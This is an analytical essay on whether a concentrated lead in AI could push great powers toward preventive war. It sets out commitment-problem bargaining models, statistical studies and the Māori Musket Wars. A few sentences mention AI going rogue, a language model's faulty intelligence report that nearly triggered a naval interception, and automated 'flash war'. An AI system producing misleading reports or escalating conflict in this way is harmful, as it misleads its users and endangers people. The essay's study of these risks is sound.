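# Concentrated AI Capability and the Risk of War Between Great Powers

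## The question and the argument in five premises

Great powers are states strong enough to fight a major war against any other state. Today they are chiefly the United States, China and Russia. Since Thucydides, the Greek historian of the fifth century BC, writers on international politics have seen uneven growth among such states as a cause of war. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived interest in the subject. A few firms, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI systems, which have commercial and military uses. If one country quickly gained a great deal of military power from AI and its rivals did not, would war between great powers become more likely?

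### The basic terms

A *power shift* is a change in how well each side would do in a war, measured by its probability of winning. For example, a state faces a power shift against it if its probability of winning is one half today and it expects that to fall to one third within five years. Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, but leaders and their advisers estimate them all the time, at least in words.

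Fear of such a shift motivates *preventive war*, which a state starts because it would rather fight now than fight or yield later from a weaker position. The US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 is an example, since the American government feared what Iraq might do with weapons of mass destruction some years later. In a *preemptive war*, a state attacks because it believes the enemy is about to attack. One of the clearest cases is Israel's strike on Egypt and then Syria in June 1967, when it expected a coordinated assault.

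A state that preempts wants to strike first because it believes an enemy intends to attack very soon with forces that already exist. A state that wages preventive war wants to fight sooner rather than later because of what it forecasts the enemy will be able to do in several years. That forecast leaves far more room for error, and the enemy may have no plan to attack at all. Preemptive war may be legal, but preventive war usually is not.

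Public debate often blurs the distinction between preemptive and preventive war. The American government, for example, described the Iraq war as preemption. Terms also vary within *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by specialists in AI and international relations. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, uses "preemptive war" for a state's attack to stop a rival from acquiring AI that the attacker would find intolerable, which is usually called preventive war. The political scientist Karl Mueller prefers the broader term *preventive attack*, which covers any forcible act, from sabotage or a cyberattack to bombing, that aims to stop a rival's future gain in power, whether or not it leads to war.

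*Dual-use technology* serves both civilian and military ends with the same equipment, knowledge or software. An AI model that finds flaws in a bank's software so that engineers can fix them can also find flaws in an enemy's air-defence network. A *control vacuum* is a period in which a new technology gives states new powers but no treaty, inspection system or authority limits their use. Nuclear weapons created one after 1945. The United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba, and set up a hotline between their capitals only after the Cuban crisis showed how easily they could miscalculate.

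*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. One such system could, for example, write software, plan an army's supplies and run a programme of laboratory research as well as a specialist in each. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people in nearly every cognitive field. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, had that kind of superiority in one field, and a superintelligence would also have it in engineering, strategy and persuasion. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the gap might be as wide as the one between people and frogs. James Fearon, a political scientist who also wrote for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, objects that "vastly exceeds human capabilities" is more a placeholder than a definition,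 since nobody can describe abilities that are assumed to be inconceivable. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses, too, were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. The argument about war requires only an AI capability that changes who would win, whether or not it counts as AGI or superintelligence.

### The argument

1. AI can shift military power quickly and by a large amount.
2. A few actors hold the capability, so the shift favours one side.
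3. No rule or promise can stop that side from exploiting its lead later.
4. One side therefore expects to do better by fighting sooner.
5. That side can fight at a cost it will accept, despite nuclear weapons.

Conclusion: the risk of war between great powers rises.

Suppose Chinese leaders learn that American firms are perhaps two years away from AI that could blind China's radars and guide swarms of drones past its defences. If the change took twenty years, Beijing could build up other forces or develop the same AI itself. If every country had access to the AI, Chinese forces would improve along with American ones. Even if the change were fast and one-sided, Washington could avert war by promising not to use its lead against China's vital interests, if Beijing could rely on the promise. But in a control vacuum, nobody can hold Washington to that promise two years later, when the United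 States would lose little by breaking it. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem* and have a formal model of how large a shift in power must be before fighting looks better than waiting. Beijing would compare a war now with whatever terms it could get later, and would choose war only if it thought it could bear the losses.

The roles can also reverse. Mueller points out that a country that had reached AGI might attack a rival before it caught up. In both cases, the attacker expects its relative power to decline.

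All five premises have to hold for the argument to work. If someone gives each premise a 70 per cent probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability that all five hold is only about 17 per cent. So someone can consistently find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion. Even if all five hold, they show only that the risk of war rises, not by how much.

### Who disputes what

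AI strategists disagree mainly about how fast and how large the shift would be. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, and he thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s and thought armies and economies would need more than a few years after that to absorb it. Sarah Kreps put full AGI fifteen to thirty years away. Estimates have fallen quickly in recent years, and Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived. Early AGI would not necessarily bring a quick military advantage. In Fearon's example, an AI has brilliant ideas for drone swarms, but people must still build the factories, train the troops and make thousands of small decisions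 before those ideas can win a battle.

A handful of firms clearly lead now, but it is less certain that a lead would last. Brundage judges that these firms cannot keep out skilled state hackers, so other states would by default stay close behind, limited mostly by their supply of compute, the specialised chips in data centres that train and run AI models. A rival that can steal the AI has less reason to attack the firm that made it. Mueller thinks China's leaders might choose this course, letting the Americans pioneer the technology while China aims to put it to better use.

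People who study arms control disagree about the premise on rules and promises. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for treaties because its civilian and military applications are so alike that inspectors would need access to a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Brundage is more hopeful about the largest systems, because they depend on chips from a few manufacturers and on data centres that are hard to hide. Rendall and colleagues mention, alongside the dangers, that AGI might even help states make binding commitments.

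Historians and political scientists have argued longest over the step from an expected decline to a decision to fight. Historians disagree about how much fear of future weakness drove leaders to start past wars, compared with ambition, loyalty to allies or misjudgement. The political scientist Kreps argues that the danger comes from a long period in which rivals cannot tell what each other's AI can do. On that view, faster and more visible progress would make war less likely, which is nearly the opposite of what the argument from power shifts implies.

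Fearon observes that before 1945 a state's safety from invasion depended on the size of its forces relative to the enemy's, but that this is no longer true of a state that can answer an invasion with nuclear weapons. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war between great powers before the bomb to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by running a greater risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more can hold out.

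This objection weakens the argument in two places. If an AI lead does not let its holder conquer a nuclear-armed rival, it shifts power less than it seems to, so the rival has less to fear from waiting. And a war to prevent the lead would expose the attacker to nuclear retaliation. Rendall and colleagues accept much of this, and find it hard to imagine either power going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". But they add that the United States did risk nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. A state could also begin with sabotage or a cyberattack, which takes far fewer resources than an invasion, though the danger would depend on whether the victim retaliated.

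### False belief in the premises

A leader can act on the five premises even if they are false. Mueller holds that the actual pace of progress towards AGI matters less for deterrence and stability than what decision-makers believe about it. The invasion of Iraq illustrates the danger, since the invaders found no large arsenal of chemical or biological weapons and no substantial nuclear programme.

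Some public statements about AI already assume that countries are racing to develop it. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who quote both statements, doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, but think it may feel compelled to if talk of a race takes hold.

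Mistaken beliefs can also keep the peace. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and policymakers who do so will not fight a war over it. Some of the premises are also easier to get wrong than others. A government can badly misjudge a rival's software, which it cannot see or count, but it is much less likely to overlook the rival's nuclear missiles.

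### Other ways in which AI could lead to war

Zachary Burdette and three colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, list six paths from AI to war. A state that gains power may see a chance for aggression, and a state losing ground may start a preventive war to stop the shift. The other four paths are aggression that AI makes easier, domestic upheaval that leaders try to deflect through conflict abroad, accidents, and bad advice from AI. The researchers think none of the six is likely to set off a major war directly, because nuclear deterrence, human oversight and established habits of crisis management still restrain leaders.

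The press has recently covered accidents and errors. *US v China* (2026), an opinion article by Cory Alpert in The Straits Times, warns that AI systems that go rogue or are operated by bad actors could start a war nobody wants. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) discusses a near miss reported by CNN. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. Brundage describes another possibility, a "flash war" in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene.

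Two countries could stumble into war in any of these ways even if their strength were equal and unchanging. Human control of weapons or better checks on AI-written intelligence would reduce that danger but do little against preventive war, which people choose deliberately and which could happen even if the AI works exactly as its makers intended. Mueller sets aside AI that starts wars independently as unlikely and avoidable, at least in the near term. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* likewise predicts that AI will not start a nuclear war on its own "anytime soon".

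AI that merely improves weapons is a separate case. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon expects AI to bring more such advantages. But the motive for preventive war comes from a rival's future gain that an attack might still prevent. An improvement that both sides share, or that has already happened, gives neither side that motive. Once the balance of power has shifted, the weaker side usually does better to make concessions than to start a war it will probably lose.

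### What past cases can show

Nobody can test the argument by experiment, so the nearest substitute is to check it against history. Leaders have faced fast power shifts before, some from new weapons and some from industrial growth, and their letters, minutes and orders show whether they reasoned as the argument supposes. The test has to include shifts that passed peacefully, because studying only wars would make every power shift seem to lead to war.

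Cases from before 1945 can show whether fast, one-sided gains and unreliable promises led states to fight, but no attacker then had to fear nuclear retaliation. Later cases include that fear, but there are few of them. AI also differs from older technologies in ways that affect the premises. Outsiders could count missiles, as Kreps notes, whereas progress in AI lies in data, code and private computing clusters, and the leading companies may have aims that differ from their governments'. AI also has more civilian uses than rifles, battleships or bombs did, and it improves more from month to month. The historical record can therefore provide a first estimate of how often leaders choose war when they expect their relative power to decline, but analysts have to adjust that estimate up or down using evidence about AI itself.

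## Why an expected loss of power can lead a state to attack

### The puzzle of costly war

Most wars end in some division of territory, money or influence. If the two sides had agreed on the same division beforehand, both would have been better off, because they would have avoided the losses of fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats the central puzzle about war as why states fight anyway. Fearon argues that an explanation of war between rational leaders has to show why they could not reach an agreement that both preferred, as well as what each side hoped to gain.

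Suppose two states have to divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each side between $30 and $70. In general, if the whole benefit is worth 1, state A wins with probability p, and war costs A and B a and b respectively, then both prefer any settlement that gives A between p − a and p + b, a range as wide as the war's combined cost, a + b.

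The same holds when one side is much stronger. If A has a 90 per cent chance of winning, war is worth $70 to A and a negative amount to B, so both should accept a split that gives A somewhat more than $70. A difference in strength changes the terms of the bargain but does not by itself explain a war. So the rise of China, or of any country with better AI, is no reason to fight unless something also stops the two sides from adjusting their bargain.

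The result assumes that there is one true probability of victory, which rational leaders know must exist; that leaders do not enjoy gambling with the survival of their states; and that the benefit can be divided. A holy city or a throne may be hard to divide, but Fearon replies that states can usually pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska, or trade one issue against another. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) adds that two states could award even an indivisible prize by lottery, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the losses of war. In practice the loser of the lottery would refuse to hand over the prize, so the obstacle is again that the states cannot trust each other to keep an agreement.

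Fearon concludes that rational states fail to agree for essentially two reasons. First, leaders have private information about their own strength or resolve, and reasons to bluff about it. For example, if two sides are dividing $100 and each is so sure of victory that it values war at $80, no division can satisfy both. Second, there is the commitment problem, which can lead to war even when the two sides agree about everything, including who is stronger.

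### The commitment problem

A rising state wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so it has every reason to promise its rival good terms for the future. But, as with Washington's promise to Beijing in the earlier example, nobody can make it keep that promise once it is stronger. By then the declining state will do better to give way than to fight at bad odds, and both sides can foresee this from the start.

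In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. His example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but its control of so much oil would have given it leverage over an economy that depended on oil. Similarly, Chinese leaders could worry about an American lead in AI without expecting an invasion, simply because they expected to have to yield one day over Taiwan or trade.

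The problem can also arise without greed or misunderstanding. In Fearon's model, each state knows the other's motives perfectly and would like to avoid the losses of fighting, so talks that clear up suspicions about intentions do not solve the problem. The declining state, too, cannot commit itself credibly. If it could bind itself to fight over any new demand, its rival would gain nothing from growing stronger, and the declining state would have no reason to attack now. But the rival knows that the declining state would rather yield when the time came.

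A rising state might avoid being attacked by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make matching gains, which reduced their reason to attack it. A state could hand over part of an AI lead in a similar way only if it could reliably share chips, models or access to them.

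### A model with numbers

A small model based on Fearon's gives the size of the shift in power needed to lead a state to attack. Two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period, such as the yearly revenue of a disputed region. The discount factor d measures how much they care about the future. If d is 0.9, a benefit next period is worth 90 per cent as much as the same benefit today, and a benefit of 1 in every period for ever is worth 1/(1 − d), or 10.

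The declining state would win a war now with probability p. From the next period on, its probability of winning is p − D, where D is the drop. The winner of a war keeps the whole benefit for good, and the war costs the declining state c, once. For that state, a war now is worth

p/(1 − d) − c.

With p = 0.5, d = 0.9 and c = 2, this comes to 5 − 2 = 3.

To keep the peace, the most that the rising state can do in the first period is hand over the entire benefit, which is worth 1. After the shift it sets the terms, and it will offer only just enough to make fighting not worth the trouble. That amount equals what a war would then be worth to the declining state, or zero if a war would be worth less than nothing. Peace is therefore worth at most

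1 + d × max(0, (p − D)/(1 − d) − c).

| Drop in the probability of winning (D) | Value of war now | Highest value of peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.03 | 3.0 | 3.43 |
| 0.078 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.10 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.20 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

War becomes the better choice for the declining state once the drop exceeds about 0.078, so a fall from 50 per cent to 42 per cent is slightly too much. Even this small drop can lead to war because the state bears the loss in every later period, while the rising state can compensate it only in the present one. With a drop of 0.10, the declining state would need 1.2 in the first period to be content, but only 1 is available.

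Spreading the decline over a longer time can remove the declining state's reason to attack. Suppose its probability of winning a war falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If the fall comes in a single step, war is worth 3 to the declining state and peace at most 1. If it comes in ten steps of 0.03, the rising state can satisfy its rival with 57 per cent of the benefit in the first period and a little less in each later period. The declining state ends up just as weak, but war is never better for it than waiting one more period.

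A period in this model is best understood as the time two governments need to strike a new bargain and carry it out. The incentive to attack depends on how much power shifts within that time. If diplomacy over Taiwan or trade takes years and an AI lead could change the military balance within months, the whole change would fall within one period. If armed forces adopt AI slowly, as Mueller expects, the change would be spread over many periods.

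The cost of war, c, hardly matters below a certain limit. Raising it from 1 to 3 moves the critical drop only from about 0.067 to 0.089. But if c exceeds 4, war now is worth less than 1, which the rising state can always offer in the first period. The declining state then keeps the peace even if it expects to lose all its power next year. The nuclear objection amounts to the claim that the cost of a war between nuclear powers lies far above this limit. A leader who believed that a strike would go unanswered would expect a much lower cost.

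Patience makes war more likely in this setting. If d is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the critical drop falls to about 0.032, because the state gives more weight to the later periods when it will be weak. When power is shifting, leaders who think in decades have more reason to act early, although they are often supposed to be easier to deal with.

The state's position before the shift also matters. With d = 0.9 and c = 2, a dominant state that would win a war with probability 0.8 has reason to attack if it expects that probability to fall by as little as 0.045. A state with less than a 0.3 probability of winning never attacks, because war would bring it less than one period's benefit. With these values, the danger comes more from a leader that expects a rival to catch up than from a laggard that expects to fall further behind.

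### How much depends on the later terms

In the model, the rising state takes everything it can once it is stronger. Powell considers the opposite case, in which the declining state still makes the offers after the shift. The declining state then has to give the rising state only what it could get by fighting, and keeps whatever both sides save by avoiding war. If each side would lose 2 by going to war in the example above, the declining state would attack only if the drop exceeded about 0.48, which is about six times the earlier critical drop.

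Real bargains presumably fall between these extremes. Allies, trade or a seat in an international body might give a declining state some say over later terms, and each would let it accept a larger shift in power. If one state's AI lead were so large that it could dictate terms, the situation would be closer to Fearon's version.

Borrowing can also help a rising state avert an attack. When a drop of 0.10 leaves it 0.2 short of what it needs to pay, it might borrow the 0.2 against its future gains. *Preventive War and Sovereign Debt* adds a bond market to the standard model for this reason, and finds that the outcome depends on the nature of the power shift and on market conditions. But lenders have to believe that the state will repay them once it is powerful, which is also a commitment problem.

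### One condition behind several kinds of war

The term "commitment problem" would explain little if it covered a different mechanism in every war. Powell argues that one condition lies behind several of them. Let M₁ and M₂ be what each state could secure by fighting, and let B be the total value of the benefits to be divided over time. State 1 is rising. Bargaining fails when

d × M₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)].

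The left side is the growth in what the rising state could secure by fighting. The right side is the surplus, which is what the two states save by staying at peace. In the example, B is 10 and each state could secure 3, so the surplus is 4. War follows if the amount the rising state could secure by fighting grows by more than 4 from one period to the next.

Powell applies the condition to preventive war, preemptive war and disputes over sources of power. Suppose states are very patient and war destroys a fifth of the benefit. A state then has reason to start a preventive war if it expects its probability of winning to fall by more than 0.25. It has reason to preempt if attacking first, rather than being attacked, raises its probability of winning by more than 0.25, because choosing to talk gives the enemy the chance to strike first. It also has reason to refuse a concession that would by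 itself move the probability by more than 0.25.

In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded that Finland give up some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns were reluctant largely because they did not trust Stalin to stop there, and their refusal led to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. Advanced AI chips resemble strategic territory because a country that gave way in a dispute over them would strengthen its rival for the next one.

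Shifts of power inside a country can have a similar effect. In one of Powell's models, the faction in government decides whether to go to war, and victory improves its chances of staying in power. Suppose the faction has a 50 per cent chance of keeping power in peacetime and a 90 per cent chance after winning a war. Suppose also that the country has an even chance of winning, that war destroys a tenth of the disputed benefit, and that whoever governs must leave a fifth of the country's share to the other faction. The ruling faction would then demand at least two thirds of the benefit to keep the peace, while the foreign state would concede at most 55 per cent. The two states therefore fight, although each country as a whole would be better off with a settlement.

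Powell also describes a reason for attack that needs no shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely, but only by spending heavily on arms in every period. At the discount factor used above, deterrence that costs 0.3 of the benefit each period costs 3 in total, which is more than a war costing 2, although a state that fights may also lose. In a 1953 letter to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, President Dwight Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely would either "drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. An endless and expensive AI race might tempt leaders to reason the same way, even if neither side ever pulled ahead.

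### Shifts that may never come

In the models so far, everyone knows that the shift will happen and when, but with a new technology nobody knows whether or when it will. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) studies a state that already has a new weapon and a rival that may acquire it in any period with some fixed probability. The leading state attacks only if its expected loss of winning probability exceeds the combined per-period cost of war to both sides and the rival's chance of acquiring the weapon is high enough.

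For example, suppose the leader would win with probability 0.8 while it alone has the weapon and 0.5 once both have it, that war costs each side 0.05 in every later period, and that the discount factor is again 0.9. The loss of 0.3 exceeds the combined cost of 0.1, so the leader has a reason to attack. But under Bas and Coe's condition, it attacks only if the rival's chance of acquiring the weapon is more than about 14 per cent per period. If the chance is 5 per cent, the leader does better to wait, keeping its advantage for now and putting off the cost of war.

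A weapons programme's chance of success usually grows as it advances, and Bas and Coe show that the case for attacking it grows too. So a leader may wait, planning to strike only when the rival is close to success, but the rival may succeed earlier than expected. This would explain why a state sometimes lets a dangerous weapon spread even though it was willing to fight to stop it. The rival also has a reason to hide its progress, since a leader who cannot tell when success is near is less likely to attack at the right moment.

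A war can start even before either side has the new weapon, but only if one state expects the other to benefit more from the technology. Its reason to attack is stronger if it also expects a war once one side has the weapon. Bas and Coe apply this to the Six-Day War of 1967, usually treated as a textbook case of preemption. They argue that Israel's nuclear programme, which had not yet produced a deliverable weapon, gave Egypt a preventive motive, though they acknowledge that the historical work behind this reading is controversial. They also think such early wars are less likely when states cannot foresee what the next technology will do. This reservation applies to AI, whose military effects are still hard to predict.

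Bas and Coe treat the arrival of the weapon as a matter of luck, like the arrival of the European ships that brought muskets to New Zealand. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid power shifts come from decisions to invest in arms. If a rival can see the investment, it can threaten war, and the threat is usually enough to stop the investment and keep the peace. If the rival cannot see it, a state may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the weapon once it is finished. Rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence.

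The earlier numbers illustrate how weak the evidence for attacking could be. Suppose two states share the benefit evenly, which is worth 5 to each if the arrangement lasts. One state may have a secret programme that would cut the other's probability of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.2 next period and leave it with almost nothing. A war now is still worth 3 to the threatened state, so it does better to attack if it thinks the programme is more than about 44 per cent likely to exist. If it acts at 45 per cent, it will be wrong more than half the time. If its losses from war are 1 instead of 2, it needs to be only 28 per cent sure. An effective form of attack that brings the attacker smaller losses, as sabotage might, therefore makes it easier to attack a rival that has no secret programme.

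Bas and Coe find that secrecy can protect a rising state, whereas Debs and Monteiro find that it can bring on an attack. In Bas and Coe's model, the rising state's rival knows that the programme exists but not how far it has got. In Debs and Monteiro's, rivals do not know whether there is a programme at all. Both kinds of uncertainty could arise with AI. Washington and Beijing know that the other country's firms are building more capable models, and each can follow at least the public releases. But because the technology is dual-use, neither can easily tell whether a given data centre is also training a system for the armed forces. The civilian use of AI also weakens the deterrence that keeps the peace in Debs and Monteiro's transparent case, because a government can hardly threaten war over every large investment in computing as credibly as it can over a bomb factory.

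### What the statistics show

The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon quotes this view but suggests that the preventive motive more often combines with other causes to make war more likely. Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, likewise treats the motive as a link of varying strength between changing power and war. On Levy's account, the motive should be stronger the faster a state expects to decline, the further behind it expects to fall, and the more likely it thinks a later war is.

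The best-known count is in *Destined for War* (2017), where the political scientist Graham Allison lists sixteen rivalries of the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. The four that did not include Britain and the United States in the early twentieth century and the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. Allison calls the pattern the Thucydides trap and applies it to the United States and China.

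Allison's finding that twelve of sixteen rivalries ended in war, a rate of 75 per cent, depends heavily on how he chose the cases. There is no complete list of rivalries, and historians more readily remember those that led to famous wars. If he overlooked eight rivalries that ended peacefully, the rate would fall to 50 per cent. Even if the sixteen cases were a random sample, the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under a half to more than nine tenths. Many of the cases also involve the same few European states in wars that grew out of one another. In addition, not all twelve wars were preventive attacks by a declining power. In 1939, for example, the attacker was Germany, which Allison lists as the rising power. The count gives some indication of how dangerous such rivalries have been, but it is a poor guide to the probability that a declining state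 will start a war.

Power-transition theory is an older and more systematic version of the idea. A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler developed it in *The War Ledger* (1980), where they argue that war is most likely when a challenger dissatisfied with the international order catches up with the leading state. In their data on the strongest powers since 1870, wars broke out only when one contender was overtaking another, and about half of these cases led to war. Unlike the argument about preventive war, the theory expects the challenger to be the more likely attacker and treats the moment of equality as especially dangerous.

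Woosang Kim and James Morrow (1992), in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, dispute the claim that war is especially likely when a rising state draws equal with its rival. They argue that leaders who can foresee a shift should respond in the same way whether it brings the rising state to 70, 100 or 130 per cent of its rival's strength. The declining state should also make concessions along the way, so that grievances do not build up until they lead to war. And if both sides expected a long and bloody war, that should deter them. Kim and Morrow conclude that power transitions cannot by themselves cause major wars. They can cause small wars, which grow when other powers join in, as Austria's war on Serbia did in 1914 and Germany's war on Poland did in 1939. On this view, an attacker may start a war between great powers without wanting one, because it believes it is choosing a limited action.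 A government that sabotaged a rival's AI programme might believe the same.

Kim and Morrow's statistical analysis also shows that measures of a state's strength have to include its allies' support. Declining states tend to look for allies, so a rising state may surpass a rival's own resources well before it surpasses those of the rival's coalition. Studies that compare only the two countries' populations, industry and armies can therefore date a power transition too early, or find one where none occurred.

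Robert Schub's *Unfair Fights*, a study of power asymmetry and preventive conflict, reaches a similar conclusion about equality in a different way. It finds that transitions near equality are not particularly dangerous, and that preventive conflict is more likely when the two sides start out very unequal. Schub explains this partly by the losses from war, which vary with the initial balance of power, and partly by the extra value that people attach to outcomes that are sure. This fits the simple model above, in which a dominant state needs a smaller drop in power to have reason to fight. If this is right, a leading AI power might be most tempted to attack while its rival is still far behind, when it expects few losses and almost sure success.

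All these studies face the difficulty that preventive war depends on what leaders expect, while most data record only the power that states already have. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tried to address this by building a statistical model that forecasts states' power. They used it to estimate each state's future probability of winning a war against a given opponent. They found that the opponent was more likely to start a war when that probability was forecast to rise, as the preventive argument implies.

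This is the most direct statistical support for the argument, but it has limits. It uses a model's forecasts as a proxy for what leaders believed, and leaders may have been more or less alarmed than the forecasts would justify. Most pairs of states in such data are not great powers, and a tendency that holds across many small conflicts may be weaker where war would be ruinous. The data also omit some of the most important cases. If Debs and Monteiro are right, a clear threat of war often deters a state from building a new weapon, in which case the data show neither a power shift nor a war.

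*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which the researchers set the size of the shift in power. People played a two-stage bargaining game. In each stage the rising side made an offer, and the declining side accepted it or fought. The rising side's probability of winning increased between the stages. Players fought fewer preventive wars when the increase was smaller. This supports the basic mechanism because alliances, ideology and old grievances could not have produced the difference, though players in an experiment risk far less than governments do.

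## Muskets in New Zealand, Prussia in 1866 and Japan in 1941

Real wars are a harder test of the preventive motive. The Musket Wars among the Māori of New Zealand, the Austro-Prussian War of 1866 and Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 all came during a marked shift in military power. The questions for each war are whether the shift was fast, whether it came from new technology, whether anyone controlled that technology, and whether leaders fought because of the shift or would have fought anyway.

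### Using a lead and stopping a decline

A state may attack because it is ahead or because it is about to fall behind, and only the second kind of attack is preventive war. The two look much alike from outside, since in both cases the state strikes while its chances are good. But if the balance of power were sure to stay as it is, a state that wants something from its victim and now has the means to take it would still attack, while a state that fears decline would leave its rival alone.

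A state can have both motives at once. If its lead is temporary, it may want its neighbour's land and also know that the neighbour will soon catch up. It then fights for the land, but does so this year rather than in ten years because its lead is shrinking.

The commitment problem explains attacks to stop a decline much better than attacks to use a lead, since a weaker rival that sees the shift in power will usually make concessions. War may still follow if the weaker side does not believe it is weaker, or if the attacker wants something that nobody would hand over. Policies that prolong a lead reassure a state that fears being overtaken, but they also give a state that wants conquest more time to attempt it.

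### The Musket Wars

The Musket Wars were a series of raids and battles among Māori tribes, mostly between 1818 and 1840. The tribes were not great powers, or even states, and even a large expedition had only hundreds of warriors. Their wars are still instructive because the new weapon came from outside and reached some tribes years before others.

At first muskets gave their owners little advantage. In 1807 or 1808 the northern tribe Ngāpuhi took some into battle at Moremonui. Their rivals Ngāti Whātua, who had only hand weapons, ambushed them while they were reloading. The Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika lost two brothers there and escaped by hiding in a swamp. According to *Hongi Hika* (Ballara, 1990), later campaigns convinced him that muskets would work if he had enough of them.

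Getting enough muskets took years of trade. European ships often called at the Bay of Islands, in Ngāpuhi territory, and Hongi protected missionaries there so that crews would think the harbour safe. In 1820 one musket cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs, according to Keane's *Musket wars*. In 1818 Hongi led a raid that destroyed some fifty villages and brought back about 2,000 captives, whom he put to work preparing flax to trade for more guns. He found a quicker way to get them when he visited England in 1820 and received presents from George IV and others. He traded most of the presents for 300 muskets in Sydney on the way home, according to *Hongi Hika*, a biography on the New Zealand government's NZHistory site. At the 1820 price, those muskets would have cost 60,000 baskets of potatoes.

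From 1821 to 1823, expeditions from the north attacked tribes around present-day Auckland and Thames, then in Waikato, and finally at Rotorua, which they reached after hauling canoes overland for twelve days. The tribes they attacked had few muskets or none. Many of the northerners' guns were faulty, and Ballara thinks panic contributed much to their victories. At Matakitaki, a fort in Waikato, many people died in the rush to escape the shooting.

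Nobody could control the musket trade. The missionaries refused to sell or repair muskets, but ships' crews sold them readily. Bas and Coe point out that no tribe could foresee where the next ship would land or stop the people there from buying. Custom restrained the use of muskets among relatives but did not protect more distant tribes. Keane notes that when northern and southern Ngāpuhi fought in 1819, they used traditional weapons to avoid large numbers of deaths.

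Bas and Coe interpret the wars as preventive. The first tribes to buy muskets expected ships to reach the others soon, so they had reason to destroy or enslave their rivals first. That incentive was real, but Bas and Coe infer the motive from it and quote no Māori leader who gave that reason. Ballara finds that Hongi's goals, such as revenge, were traditional, and that he made no effort to occupy the land of those he defeated. If he had mainly wanted to keep other tribes from arming, the surest way would have been to hold the harbours where ships might call. He would probably have raided his rivals even if they could never have obtained muskets. The first tribes to get muskets were therefore mainly using their lead to pursue older aims, though knowing it would not last may have made them hurry.

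Some historians doubt that muskets caused the wars. In a later book, *Taua*, Ballara argues that the tribes would have fought over old grievances anyway and that muskets only made the fighting more destructive. NZHistory reports that Ballara and the historian James Belich give more weight to another import, the potato. Ritual required men to grow the traditional sweet potato, but women and slaves could grow potatoes, which freed men to fight and fed them far from home.

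Nobody knows how many people died. Keane puts the toll from direct and indirect causes at around 20,000, and other estimates go up to 40,000, out of a population of perhaps 100,000. Death counts for single battles differ even more. Some accounts of Hongi's revenge on Ngāti Whātua in 1825 give 1,000 enemy dead, while Hongi said 100.

As muskets spread, easy victories became rare. Ngāpuhi had lost their dominance by about 1825, and in 1832 Waikato drove back a Ngāpuhi invasion. Defenders rebuilt their forts with a light outer fence to slow a charge, an inner stockade to shoot through and a trench behind it for the marksmen. Te Papa, the national museum, dates uneasy truces to around 1830, when almost all the tribes had muskets. Exhaustion and European diseases helped to end the fighting, as well as equal armament. But some of the most destructive campaigns took place while a few tribes had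 hundreds of muskets and their neighbours had almost none.

### Prussia in 1866

In 1866 two great powers, Prussia and Austria, fought for control of Germany, then a loose confederation of nearly forty states. Prussia won in seven weeks.

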